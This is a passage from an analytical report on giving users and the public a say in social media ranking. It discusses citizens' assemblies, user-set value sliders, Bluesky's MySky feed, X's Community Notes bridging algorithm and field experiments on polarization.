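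For *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, the participants discussed a draft list of values in small groups. The authors then added every value mentioned in the transcripts, in the literature that participants had recommended and in a follow-up survey, and merged and edited the entries over several rounds. Participants therefore supplied ideas, but the authors, many of whom worked at companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, chose the final wording.

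That wording could matter if someone used the list for scoring. Eleven entries come under well-being and five under public discourse, so a platform that weighted every entry equally would count well-being more than twice as heavily as public discourse. The authors didn't intend the list as a formula, and they describe conflicts that it can't resolve. For example, inferring that a user has a disease may violate their privacy, even though early information might help them.

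HERMES, a project at the Slovak research institute KInIT, used the list to compare what different groups want. *D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS* (Kompan, 2026) describes the team's work with an online retail company. The researchers first sorted stakeholders by how strongly the recommender affected them and how much influence they had over its design, to recruit people who were strongly affected but often overlooked. Participants rated 31 values on a five-point scale. Company representatives, outside stakeholders and developers then attended separate three-hour workshops to discuss scenarios in which their top values conflicted.

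KInIT's *Project HERMES* reports that the company's representatives favoured organisational goals and efficiency, while outsiders favoured users' well-being and effects on society. Developers preferred values they could build into software, such as accuracy and explainability. A company that leaves the choice of goals to its developers may therefore get the values that are easiest to program. The finding is plausible, but it is weak evidence about managers or developers in general, because the study covered one company and Kompan doesn't say how many people took part.

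The team turned the discussions into a checklist of 23 requirements and applied it to two websites. Booking.com met six and failed eight, and the team reached no verdict on the other nine. Martinus, a Slovak bookseller, met five and failed 11, with no verdict on seven. For both sites, the requirements left without a verdict included avoiding paid recommendations that conflict with users' interests and checking whether some stakeholders are at a disadvantage. Kompan notes that judging some requirements takes inside knowledge of the platform.

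Some requirements also conflict. The recommender must use categories such as "LGBTQ+ friendly", but it must not use sensitive information to profile people. A traveller who keeps choosing that category gives the site such information. The site could use the choice for one search and then discard it, but the checklist leaves that decision to the designer.

### Citizens' assemblies and company forums

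A citizens' assembly lets people without a professional interest in a subject spend days or weeks studying it before they make recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers invite a random sample of the population and then choose members by lottery from those who accept. Governments have used such assemblies to address online speech. One held in Germany in 2024, on disinformation, also considered input from thousands of people online.

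Canada's Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression had 42 members, who spent more than 40 hours on the subject and agreed on 43 recommendations, according to The Tyee (2026). They wanted platforms to owe users a duty of care, and they wanted a federal commission to oversee the platforms and demand more transparency. These proposals would affect who supervises a ranking without setting how it should order posts. In April 2026 The Tyee was still recommending them as a guide for the future.

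A citizens' forum in the German state of Baden-Württemberg presented 44 recommendations on the media in January 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *making media fit for the future* highlights some of them, including a social media ban for children up to the age of ten and limits on smartphones in schools. Perhaps members of the public naturally ask who should use a feed, or who should police it, before they ask how much a comment should count in its ranking.

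Meta has organised larger forums. It first ran pilots on misleading climate content with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The subject is close to ranking because a platform can show such posts to fewer people. The consultancy found the results encouraging and said Meta could refine and test the options participants had shortlisted. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries then took part in a forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, according to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped run it. In a 2023 forum, Meta asked 1,545 people in four countries about chatbots. The next forum, described in the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), covered how AI agents should offer "proactive, personalized experiences", which is close to recommending things that nobody has requested.

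Ranking changes are hard to trace to any of these bodies. In *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), Meta promised to publish a response to the metaverse forum and explain any action it took. Meta says more generally that forum results "inform product and policy decisions". Before Meta published the results of the chatbot forum, a company representative told Democracy Technologies that it was still working out how best to use such input. A forum could have influenced staff without leaving a public trace, but participants can't check that, and these commitments don't oblige Meta to do what participants recommend.

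### Options that nobody offered

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue that collecting people's preferences can exclude what they most want. Their example is a school assignment system that San Francisco introduced in 2011. Families could rank any of the city's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm satisfied their choices as far as available places allowed. The schools remained segregated, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

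Better optimisation couldn't have fixed this. Robertson and Salehi found that parents relied on their friends' views of which schools were "best", and that a lack of school buses limited the choices of families without a car. Such a family may rank a nearby school first because it can't reach the others, but the algorithm would treat that ranking as the family's preference. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but families can't request those by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated.

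Robertson and Salehi still think that collecting preferences can build trust when people have roughly equal power and resources, and they cite the food-charity study in support. They would also let people vote on the system's rules as well as its results, and discuss which factors it should consider. The charity did part of this by taking its factors from interviews. But a pantry that has to refuse meat because it has no refrigerator can't ask for one by choosing between two recipients.

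Technical tools can help people discuss the rules. In 2014 a doctoral student, Matt Kasman, simulated a San Francisco proposal to give local children priority over those from underserved neighbourhoods in school admissions. He found that it would hinder equal access, and officials rejected it. A platform could similarly show an assembly the feeds that different weights would produce and their likely effects on creators. Participants would also need a way to reject all of those feeds and ask for another.

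### Who takes part

All but one of the charity study's participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The study didn't include the people who eat the donated food. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them, partly because the clients had little experience of how the charity allocates food, and partly because the charity lacked their contact details. The researchers planned to recruit more widely in later work.

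A lottery is better than accepting whoever replies to an email, but people with little free time or interest in the subject may still decline the invitation. A lottery can also miss small groups. An assembly of 42 people drawn at random has about a 43% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If that group receives much of the abuse on a platform, the assembly could discuss harassment without hearing from its main targets.

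HERMES deals with that problem by recruiting people who are strongly affected but have little influence. However, organisers then have to decide who counts as strongly affected, and the resulting group can't be treated as a representative sample of the public. A platform could use both methods, taking evidence from affected groups and leaving the decision to a randomly chosen assembly.

### Consultation without power

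Lee and colleagues distinguish direct participation, in which people's input becomes part of the algorithm, from mediated participation, in which designers hear the input and then decide. The charity study was direct, at least as an experiment, while Meta's forums and HERMES were mediated. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) argues that participatory AI has no shared set of principles, so a company can describe either kind as "participation".

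Critics worry that consultation helps a company justify decisions it would have made anyway, which Lazar calls participation theatre. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause "participation fatigue", and the people who keep taking part may then be unusually patient or committed to a cause. *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that declining to take part can itself be a form of participation. It also describes how low-paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk use a tool called Turkopticon to rate their employers, which gives them some influence even though they have no formal role in the company's decisions.

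Mediated participation can still be useful. The charity's staff corrected a false belief about volunteers by looking at their models, and they would have learned the same thing even if the models had never voted. If a company promises to respond publicly, people can also notice more easily when it ignores advice. The objection that participation gives the company cover would be weaker still if the company said beforehand which decisions were open and what would happen if it disagreed with the result. Without such a commitment, a forum that can recommend anything on a question the company chose has less power than a small committee that sets one weight.

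### From one charity to a billion users

A platform can't ask a billion people to spend four or five hours building personal models, but it could ask a random sample of them. A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether it is drawn from a city or the whole world.

The problem of speed can probably be solved too. The charity's software took about five seconds per donation, and Lee and colleagues say that their system doesn't suit decisions needed in under a second. A large feed has to rank hundreds or thousands of posts almost instantly. However, a platform could have the personal models vote in advance on many example feeds, then train one fast formula to imitate the results. The personal models would be harder to build for a feed, because it may use hundreds of factors, while the charity used only eight that people could understand. Somebody would have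 to condense those hundreds into a few that participants could discuss, and that person's choices could influence the outcome.

Most users wouldn't take part if a platform consulted only a sample, though, and taking part seems to have produced much of the trust in Pittsburgh. Participants saw their own models, compared them with other people's and met the researchers. If a platform consulted 1,000 users out of a billion, the rest would know only that strangers had decided for them. They might accept the decision if they trusted the selection process, but the charity study provides no evidence either way.

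The charity's stakeholders also agreed on most of the basics. They all preferred to send food to poorer areas, and differed mainly over how to weigh poverty against travel time. They disagreed about whether to favour large or small recipients, but gave size little weight. On a political feed, people may disagree strongly about whether an angry protest should rank higher or lower, and an average of their views could satisfy nobody. Lee and colleagues say their method still needs testing in groups with polarised opinions, and that such groups might have to deliberate together as well as vote.

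People might also divide power differently when the operator makes money from the ranking. In Pittsburgh, participants gave the staff 46% of the votes because they knew the operation, and the charity's mission overlapped with the other groups' goals. A company that sells advertising also knows its operation best, but users who gave it the same share would have to trust it to vote against its own revenue when their interests required it. Outsiders would also have more reason to interfere if money were at stake. Lee and colleagues think manipulation is unlikely in their system because nobody can predict how one model will affect future decisions, but a political campaign or marketing firm that controlled hundreds of participants could simply push one weight up.

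Large platforms also contain smaller communities, some of which resemble the charity more than the platform as a whole. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct participation suits communities that already govern themselves, such as those on Reddit, and *The Right to AI* proposes combining local autonomy with common guidelines. Members of a gardening forum could reasonably set the weights for their own page, but if the forum's posts spread into other people's feeds, those people would need a say too.

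## Studies of users setting their own ranking

A platform can let each person set their own ranking instead of merging everyone's priorities into one. The usual argument for this is autonomy, but there are also practical reasons, one of which is that a single ranking can't suit users who want conflicting things. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some users wanted to avoid unreliable posts entirely, while others wanted to see the misinformation their relatives were seeing so they could discuss it with them.

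Users can only adjust a ranking by features the software can detect, which for a long time were a post's author, words and rough topic. Language models can now also estimate whether a post expresses values such as ambition or tolerance, so a platform can offer a slider for each value.

### Turning values into weights

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built such sliders from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Schwartz holds that people in all cultures recognise the same values but rank them differently. The current version has 19 values arranged in a circle, with values that share a motive next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

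| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity, humility |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources, face (reputation) |
| Openness to change | Self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions, stimulation, hedonism |

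The language model GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, along with definitions of the values and two examples that the researchers rated by hand. It rates how strongly the post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the total:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

This is the same weighted sum as in an ordinary value function, except that each *v* describes the post rather than the viewer's likely response to it. Suppose someone sets the weight on caring to 1 and on achievement to −0.5. A post about a nurse winning an award, rated 5 for caring and 4 for achievement, scores 5 − 2 = 3. A thank-you note to a neighbour, rated 4 for caring and 0 for achievement, scores 4 and ranks higher. Posts with equal scores stay in the order the platform gave them.

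The scale gives a rating of 0 both to posts that contradict a value and to posts unrelated to it, so an intolerant rant and a photo of a cat both get 0 for tolerance. Raising the tolerance slider moves tolerant posts above both, but it can't rank the rant below the photo.

### Recognising your own settings

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people could see the effect of these weights. A browser extension collected posts from each participant's own "For You" feed on X. The researchers then showed the participant two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by values. All the participants lived in the United States.

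In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a 57-question survey about their values and then saw four pairs of feeds. One feed in each pair was ranked by a single value that the person had rated highly, and the person had to say which feed contained more content reflecting that value. Participants were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 37% got all four right, which only 6% would do by chance.

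Some values were much easier to recognise than others. People recognised feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time, compared with 62% for self-directed actions and 47% for interpersonal conformity. The researchers suggest that some concepts are harder to explain, and that X's ranking already favours values such as novelty, so ranking by them changes the feed less.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and watched the feed change as they did. Everyone saw all 19 sliders, but depending on their group, they could move at most one, two, three, four, five or all of them. They then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings, in four rounds with new posts.

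The percentages overstate how often people recognised the feed, because a person who can't tell the feeds apart will still be right half the time. The last column below shows how often people would have to recognise the feed to produce each result, if they guessed in the remaining rounds.

| Setting | Correct answers | Implied rate of real recognition |
|---|---|---|
| One value, taken from the survey | 76.1% | 52% |
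| One slider moved | 72.6% | 45% |
| More than one slider moved | 61.5% | 23% |

Recognition fell when people moved a second slider, but did not clearly fall further when they moved more than two. The researchers had not planned to compare moving one slider with moving several, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues attribute the drop to the mental effort of keeping several concepts in mind at once. People didn't report significantly more effort with more sliders, though some who had all 19 felt overwhelmed, and some who could move only five wanted more. The way posts are scored probably contributes to the drop as well. With one slider at 1, every post near the top strongly expresses the same value, if enough such posts are available. With five sliders at 1, a post can score 6 by expressing one value strongly or three values weakly, so the top of the feed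 is a mixture.

The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because ranking by values brings up posts that express values of any kind. A participant could have picked the more earnest of the two feeds without recognising their own settings. The researchers repeated part of the second experiment with a randomly shuffled feed in place of X's ranking and got similar results, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. A harder test would compare the participant's feed with one built from somebody else's slider settings.

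### A different feed, and perhaps a better one

Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the order of the value-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. The researchers compared the two using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.06. Leaving ties aside, this means the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from a random shuffle. Tau for individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

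Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. A tau near zero isn't enough to support that, since sorting the posts alphabetically would give a similar result. The posts compared had also all reached the "For You" feed already, so X's ranking had determined which posts were included, though not their final order.

Users' slider settings are better evidence. They usually matched the values users had reported in the survey, with an average correlation of 0.39. The researchers also scored how strongly each feed expressed each value by adding up the ratings of its posts, with higher positions counting more. The maximum score is about 42. In X's order, hedonism scored 8.9 and stimulation 7.1, while values with a social focus averaged only 1.6. The users' settings raised self-transcendence values by 4.5 points on average and openness to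 change by 3.8, but self-enhancement and conservation by only about 1.3 each. Users therefore asked for more concern for others, but also for more openness to change, which includes the novelty and pleasure already common in X's feed.

Neither experiment shows that people preferred the feeds they had made. A person might turn up tolerance, correctly identify the resulting feed and still find it dull. Each participant had only one session, and the researchers say that only a longer study could show whether people would keep choosing such a feed over the usual one.

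### Whose reading of a post

Sliders like these rely on the assumption that a post expresses a definite amount of each value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, tested this by asking 1,079 people to rate 30 posts each, from a set of 5,211 from real users' X feeds. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it strongly expressed universal concern and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed widely about humility. Some read it as a reminder not to judge strangers too quickly, and others saw little of that in it.

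Across the whole set, people's ratings agreed only weakly with one another, and a standard language model's ratings agreed with them even less. This seems to contradict a check by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues on 4,562 posts from the same dataset. In that check, GPT-4o's ratings differed from the mean human rating by 0.95 points on average, while an individual rater's differed from the mean of the other raters by 1.07.

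Both results can be true. Suppose four people rate a post's humility as 0, 0, 6 and 6, and the model rates it 3. The model matches the mean of the four ratings exactly, while each person is 4 points away from the mean of the other three. The model therefore does better on this test than every human rater, even though its rating is 3 points away from each of theirs.

A slider marked "humility" controls what the model labels as humility, which may differ from what the user means by it. Epstein and colleagues propose learning how each person interprets such terms from a small number of posts that the person rates. The rank correlation with people's own ratings was 66% higher for these personalised predictions than for other people's ratings, and 28% higher than for the consensus. These are relative gains from a low base. A 66% gain would raise a correlation of 0.30, for example, to about 0.50.

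Personal labels suit a personal slider but are no use for a rule that applies to everybody, such as demoting hostile posts across a whole platform, because an author needs to know which standard their post failed. Such a rule needs one shared labeller, and where readers disagree, choosing how it labels a post is a policy decision. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that language models may over-represent Western values, though they note this is hard to check when no correct label exists.

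### Describing the goal in words

Some goals are difficult to express as a list of ratings. A designer or user can describe the goal in a sentence or two and have a language model rank the items. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on YouTube's suggestions for political and news viewing. The study used 9,848 short stretches of real viewing by 97 American adults. Each stretch was paired with the 30 videos that YouTube suggested when software replayed the person's history.

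Three language models received one of two instructions. The first was only to put videos in the order that best fitted the person's recent viewing. The second was also to include a wider range of topics and political views, and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower.

With the plain instruction, the models matched people's interests better than YouTube did, but narrowed the range of political views near the top of the ranking. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos before. The third, which refuses most explicitly partisan requests, didn't. The longer instruction substantially reduced exposure to these videos with all three models. Its rankings were somewhat less relevant than those from the plain instruction, but still more relevant than YouTube's own.

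Nobody chose videos from the reordered lists, so relevance was measured partly by how high a list ranked the suggestion most similar to the video the person actually watched next. The labels for problematic videos were also rough. The two people who rated the test videos agreed only moderately, and about four in ten of the videos the automated labeller flagged were not problematic.

Even so, the study identifies a risk in setting a feed by typing a request. The plain instruction narrowed the political range even though it never mentioned politics. In further tests with invented viewing histories, the models gave more weight to topic than to party on abortion and immigration, but more weight to party on elections. A user who asks for "more of what I like" cannot know whether the model will favour topic or party.

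### Topics and objectives

Most of the controls available today concern topics. Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users an editable list of interests inferred from their activity. It began with short videos in October 2025. It spread to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Facebook has a version too. In October it added a chatbot that takes requests in plain language, and began asking some users follow-up questions when they mark a post as interesting or not (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

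The sliders on MySky, the adjustable feed on Bluesky, also change the objective. By default, they weight a post's engagement and constructiveness scores equally. Suppose two posts discuss the same football match. A furious one scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a thoughtful one scores 0.4 and 0.7.

| | Furious post | Thoughtful post |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 0.80 | 0.40 |
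| Engagement only, plus 0.3 for the topic "football" | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Equal weights on engagement and constructiveness | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Asking for more football raises both posts, and asking for less lowers both, but the furious one stays above the other either way. A topic setting that treats all football posts alike cannot change their order. Moving half the weight to constructiveness reverses it.

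Topic controls can still matter a lot to the people who use them. Someone trying to give up gambling may want betting posts gone and not care how the platform ranks the rest. But someone who wants to follow politics without the rage can't get that by choosing more or less politics. Facebook's chatbot may blur the distinction between choosing topics and setting the objective, since people can type "fewer posts that make me angry". That request is about the objective, and a system organised around a list of interests may have no good way to carry it out.

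AT Protocol's *MySky* lists reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect and genuine attempts to communicate across differences as "constructive". *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) adds that angry posts and strong disagreement can qualify. This partly answers the worry that such a score would silence protest, but software has to recognise constructive anger, and the disagreements that Epstein and colleagues found suggest that readers won't always agree on which posts show it. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" at least shows users how much each component contributed to a post's position. MySky's makers also plan to let users describe their ideal feed in their own words and have a language model score posts against the description.

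### Few users, strong defaults and weak controls

The figure of 60,000 daily users is MySky's own count, which Stray (2026) reported in late August in *GreenEarth is now MySky*. *Активна база користувачів Bluesky скорочується* (Сизов, 2026) reports an estimate from the analytics firm Similarweb that about 3 million people a day used Bluesky's mobile app in July. On those figures, roughly 2% of Bluesky's daily users open MySky, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same people. That is a respectable share for one independent feed among thousands, but it might be lower elsewhere because Bluesky attracts people who dislike conventional platforms. The 60,000 also includes people who open the feed but never touch a slider.

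Low use is hard to interpret because people may be content with what they have, may not know about the alternative, or may doubt that it would make a difference. The numbers can also be misleading, as they are for Attie, Bluesky's own tool for building a feed by typing what you want (*Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*). By 31 March, 142,695 users had blocked Attie's account and only 2,259 followed it. But Stronach points out in *Bluesky trials agentic social app* that many users subscribe to shared lists that automatically block AI accounts, and several of those lists included Attie. The figures therefore reflect attitudes to AI more than demand for control over feeds.

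Whatever the reason, low use makes the default settings more important. In the panel that DiResta and Kramer show, MySky takes 30% of its posts from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from the user's known interests, and 25% from posts popular across the network. These settings are reasonable, but many users will never change them. Laws that require platforms to offer a feed without profiling have the same problem if few people switch to it.

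Some controls also do less than they appear to. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that when a Facebook user adds an interest, the system gives it extra weight only for a limited period. This helps people who lose interest in something and forget to update their settings. But once the period ends, the ranking presumably goes back to following the person's clicks. Someone who asks for astronomy but keeps watching street fights would then be shown more street fights again, even if the request better reflected what they wanted.

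The pool of candidate posts also limits what a control can do. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues could only reorder a couple of hundred posts that X had already chosen, so raising the achievement slider did nothing if none of them expressed achievement. A platform that offered value sliders at the last stage of ranking but selected candidates by predicted engagement would have the same problem. Blind tests like theirs would be a good way to expose it, because a control does little for people who can't tell a feed with their settings from one without them.

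### Harm that no personal setting reaches

Personal settings do little to reduce harm to other people. In the earlier example of the heated feed, if 2% of the 1,000 users switched to the calm feed, the harm to each person would fall only from 5 points to 4.9.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far each user can adjust a value, so that nobody can silence opposing values completely. A platform might keep the amount of tolerance in every feed between the 10th and 90th percentiles for all users. A person who set tolerance to −1 would still see as much of it as somebody at the 10th percentile. They propose setting the limits by social choice or other democratic methods, which returns the decision to a group. They also acknowledge the danger that a platform or a government could use the same scoring system to apply one set of weights to everyone.

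### Ranking by independent providers

Users who don't trust a platform to build good controls could get their ranking from someone else. Under a proposal often called middleware, the platform carries the posts and independent providers compete to rank them. People could then drop a ranking they disliked and keep their contacts. This would weaken one of Lazar's objections to treating continued use as consent, which is that leaving a dominant network means losing touch with everyone on it.

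Bluesky already works this way. Anyone can publish a feed for it, and thousands exist. MySky, run from UC Berkeley and Georgetown, has far more control than a browser extension that reorders the posts X has chosen, because it selects its own candidates from the whole network. But this requires taking in and analysing every new post, which costs thousands of dollars a month, according to AT Protocol. MySky therefore offers its system to other developers and publishes its code. The project invites other platforms to "steal our algorithm" (Stray, 2026, *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*).

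Providers would still need money, and one funded by advertising would have the same reason to maximise engagement as the platform it replaced. The app would also have to show new users some feed first, so whoever chose that feed would still have the power of setting the default. A closed platform has little reason to give rivals access to its posts.

Competition between providers also doesn't protect people from the effects of feeds they don't use. One provider could attract users by promoting more heated posts than any platform would risk its reputation on, and the targets of the resulting hostility couldn't stop it by switching providers. Limits like those Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest could apply to every provider on a network, but only if someone had the authority to impose them.

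## Field experiments that replaced the ranking objective

A company can apply one rule to every feed on its network, or it could change the objective itself, for instance by favouring posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. X already uses this approach, called bridging-based ranking, to choose which notes to show under misleading posts. Researchers have tried related objectives on ordinary feeds and tested the effects of removing engagement ranking altogether.

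### How Community Notes looks for agreement

X calls its system Community Notes. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply counted these ratings, whichever political camp had more raters could decide what appeared. As Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains, X's software instead predicts each rating from several terms:

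predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of the person rating.
- fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- iₙ is the quality of the note, meaning whatever helpfulness the other terms don't explain.

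The software finds the values that best fit the whole record of ratings, without any data on people's politics. Two people who keep disagreeing therefore end up far apart on the scale. X publishes a note if its quality term is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

In this invented example, 80 raters belong to one camp (fᵤ = 1) and 20 to the other (fᵤ = −1). For each rater, μ and leniency add up to 0.3.

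| | Large camp: "helpful" | Small camp: "helpful" | All raters | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Quality (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 80% | 70% | 78% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

For note A, quality plus viewpoint must equal 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 to match the large camp's ratings, and quality minus viewpoint must equal 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 to match the small camp's. Averaging the two gives a quality of only 0.30, because the model attributes much of the large camp's support to shared viewpoint. Note B has fewer supporters but passes the threshold because they come from both camps.

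Until February 2022, X used a form of majority rule. A note needed 84% of its raters to call it helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). That rule would have published note A and held back note B.

The example leaves out a penalty that keeps a note's quality score close to zero until enough people have rated it. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings that show no helpfulness. If the viewpoint term stays fixed, note B's 0.45 shrinks to 0.45 × 100/109 = 0.41 with 100 ratings and to 0.38 with 50, which is below the 0.40 threshold. The penalty stops a handful of friends from getting a note published, but it also means that a "helpful" rating can push a borderline note below the threshold. For example, if a generous rater's predicted rating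 is 0.7 before the software accounts for the note, a "helpful" from that person exceeds the prediction by only 0.3, which is less than 0.40.

According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X also gives each rater and each note only one viewpoint number, "to avoid overfitting". If people disagree along two separate lines, such as party and a foreign war, raters who are far apart on X's scale may agree on the subject of the note.

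### Accurate notes that often come too late

The quality term measures agreement across camps rather than truth, but the published notes still seem good. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. He also cites studies in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

The weakness of notes is their limited coverage. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Meta, which adopted X's open-source algorithm in January 2025, reports publishing 6%. Earlier studies found that roughly 80% of a post's engagement happened before a note became visible. If a note halves the remaining engagement, it prevents only about a tenth of the total.

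Part of the problem is a shortage of ratings. Laprevotte found that, among notes that failed only the quality threshold, about a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 publications, and raters sampled from the wider population judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. But when both systems published a note, the new rule published it a median of only 0.9 hours sooner, so most of the delay would remain.

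Requiring agreement also gives organised groups a way to block notes. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

The 2022 change is also a rare chance to see how people respond when everybody gets a new objective at once. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after it. Afterwards, contributors divided less cleanly into two opposing groups but were more negative about one another's notes, with negative interactions rising from 32% to 39% of the total. Negativity may have risen because new contributors must show that their ratings match the eventual consensus before they can write notes, and spotting a flaw is less work than checking a note's sources.

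The new rule also classified fewer notes. Outside evaluators gave higher average marks to a sample from after the change, but the difference could be due to chance. Because X switched everyone on the same day, Bertani and colleagues had no comparison group, and other changes on the platform may have contributed. They found the same pattern among contributors who were active in both periods, so new contributors can't explain all of it.

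### Five rankings on three platforms

People rate little of what they read on a feed, so software has to predict which posts will bridge a divide. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest independent test of such predictions in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They invited researchers to submit new rankings, chose three entries with the help of academic judges and added two rankings of their own.

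The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. A browser extension intercepted the posts that Facebook, Reddit and X had selected for each participant, and a server could reorder, remove or add posts before the page displayed them. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or to get one of five alternatives on all three platforms:

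- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if classifiers detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but also moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, for instance with posts in which conservatives took positions usually associated with liberals.
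- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The researchers measured it by asking people to rate their feelings about each party's voters from 0 to 100, and to say how comfortable they were having friends from each side. Below, polarization and reported experience are in standard deviations, and use is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results that would occur less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect.

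| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook use | X use | Reddit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
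| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

A fall of 0.027 standard deviations is very small. On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties averages about 40 degrees, and the new rankings narrowed it by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so the change reverses about two and a half years of growth. However, the margin of error on that estimate is also about 1.5 degrees, so on this measure alone the true effect could be close to zero. The evidence for the combined index is somewhat stronger.

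Participants appeared to feel a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own, though neither change is statistically clear by itself. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, news knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how much opponents support it.

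People reported slightly worse experiences, measured by an index of whether they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into the feed. Stray and colleagues also suggest that news about politics may be unpleasant to read even when it reduces hostility.

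### Pooling, dropouts and desktop use

The researchers announced before the experiment that they would pool the results from the five rankings. Pooling makes a small effect easier to detect, and it shows whether rankings designed by informed researchers reduce polarization on average. But no platform could install the average of five rankings. All five estimates for polarization are below zero, but only two are statistically clear, and the experiment was too small to show whether any ranking works better than another.

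Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is probably the strongest option for a platform, since it reduced polarization without detectably worsening people's experiences. Its true effect may still be smaller than the estimated 0.042, because the best of five results tends to be partly due to chance. Diverse Approval, the option most similar to Community Notes, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. That is only weak evidence against bridging, because a language model predicted what each party would approve of, and the researchers didn't systematically check its predictions against real people's opinions.

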